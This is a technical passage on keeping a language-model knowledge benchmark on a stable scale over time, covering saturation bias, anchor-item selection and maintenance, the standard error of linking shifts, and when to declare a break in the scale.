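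The rule slightly underestimates the ability of the three models that define saturation. Suppose all items are equally hard, and each of the three models independently answers 80% correctly. The rule removes the 51% of items that all three get right, and each model's accuracy on the rest is 59%. With the difficulties held fixed, each model's estimated ability is about 1.0 logit too low, while the estimate for a new model of equal ability is unaffected. The bias is smaller when items differ widely in difficulty. Retiring items by their estimated difficulty, or using other models to define saturation, largely avoids the bias.

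The study's main question was whether correct answers to saturated items still contain information about ability. A language-model judge that compared pairs of full transcripts predicted ability on the harder items with a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for assigning each new model the earlier models' average. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. A short factual answer such as "Vienna" gives a judge much less to compare, so writing harder items seems better for graph questions.

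### Choosing and maintaining the anchors

The evaluator should choose anchors from items that a panel has already calibrated and a person has checked, using each fact in only one anchor. Places of birth and dates of death are good choices because only a correction can change them. The facts should all predate the earliest cut-off among the models being compared.

The anchors also have to resemble the rest of the test. *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests* (2018) cites research recommending that anchors match a test's content, statistics and dimensions, so a test with multi-hop questions needs multi-hop anchors. Habba and colleagues' predictions were much worse when they chose only the most discriminating items as anchors than when they spread the anchors over the full range of difficulty and discrimination.

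The standard error of the mean shift determines how many anchors are enough:

SE(v) = √((SE_old² + SE_new² + τ²) / K)

where K is the number of anchors, the first two terms are the typical standard errors of an anchor's difficulty in each calibration, and τ is the standard deviation of real changes in difficulty. If τ is 0.3, an error of 0.05 logits takes about 70 anchors with panels of 100 independent models, and about 150 with panels of 30. Errors also build up over a chain of links. Four links with independent errors of 0.05 give a total error of 0.10, but a steady leak that adds 0.05 each time gives a bias of 0.20.

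For each new version of the test, the evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Compare every anchor's triples with the current graph, and remove anchors whose facts or answer keys have changed.
2. Rerun a few open-weight models on the old anchors with the original settings. Their weights have not changed, so a clear change in their scores points to the prompt, the grader or the software.
3. Calibrate the new items together with the anchors, compute a robust shift, and inspect any anchor more than about three standard errors away from it.
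4. Compare published anchors with unpublished ones. If new models do better than expected only on the published ones, assume a leak and stop using them.
5. Retire anchors that nearly every current model passes, but keep their difficulties on file for testing weaker models.
6. Add replacements while enough old anchors remain to link them, and record why each anchor left.

An outlying anchor may still be sound. If the outliers in step 3 have correct answer keys and all concern film, they should stay in the test, because language models may have improved more on film than on other subjects.

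### When to declare a break in the scale

Letting models write out their reasoning, giving credit for abstentions, or drawing questions from a different graph changes what θ measures, so no set of anchors can put the new scores on the old scale. The evaluator can run both versions of the test on the same language models to show how the results differ, but should not present them as one trend.

In other cases the anchors show that no single conversion works. Suppose 35 one-hop anchors give a shift of 0.3 and 35 two-hop anchors give a shift of 0.9. With panels of 100 models and τ at 0.3, the difference between the shifts has a standard error of about 0.10, so the two shifts clearly differ. The average shift of 0.6 would be wrong for both kinds of question, but the evaluator could still continue a separate scale for each.

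The evaluator also needs to break the scale when the link is too uncertain for the intended comparison. A link with a standard error of 0.15 logits is too imprecise to detect progress of 0.2 logits, however many questions each model answers. The link is also inadequate for that purpose if removing one subject or one family of models changes the shift by more than 0.2. These limits depend on the purpose of the test, so the evaluator should set them before seeing which models benefit.

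After a break in the scale, the new one has its own zero and a new name, and the old results stay unchanged. The evaluator should run as many language models as possible on both versions of the test and publish their answers to each item, so that others can try to link the two scales later.
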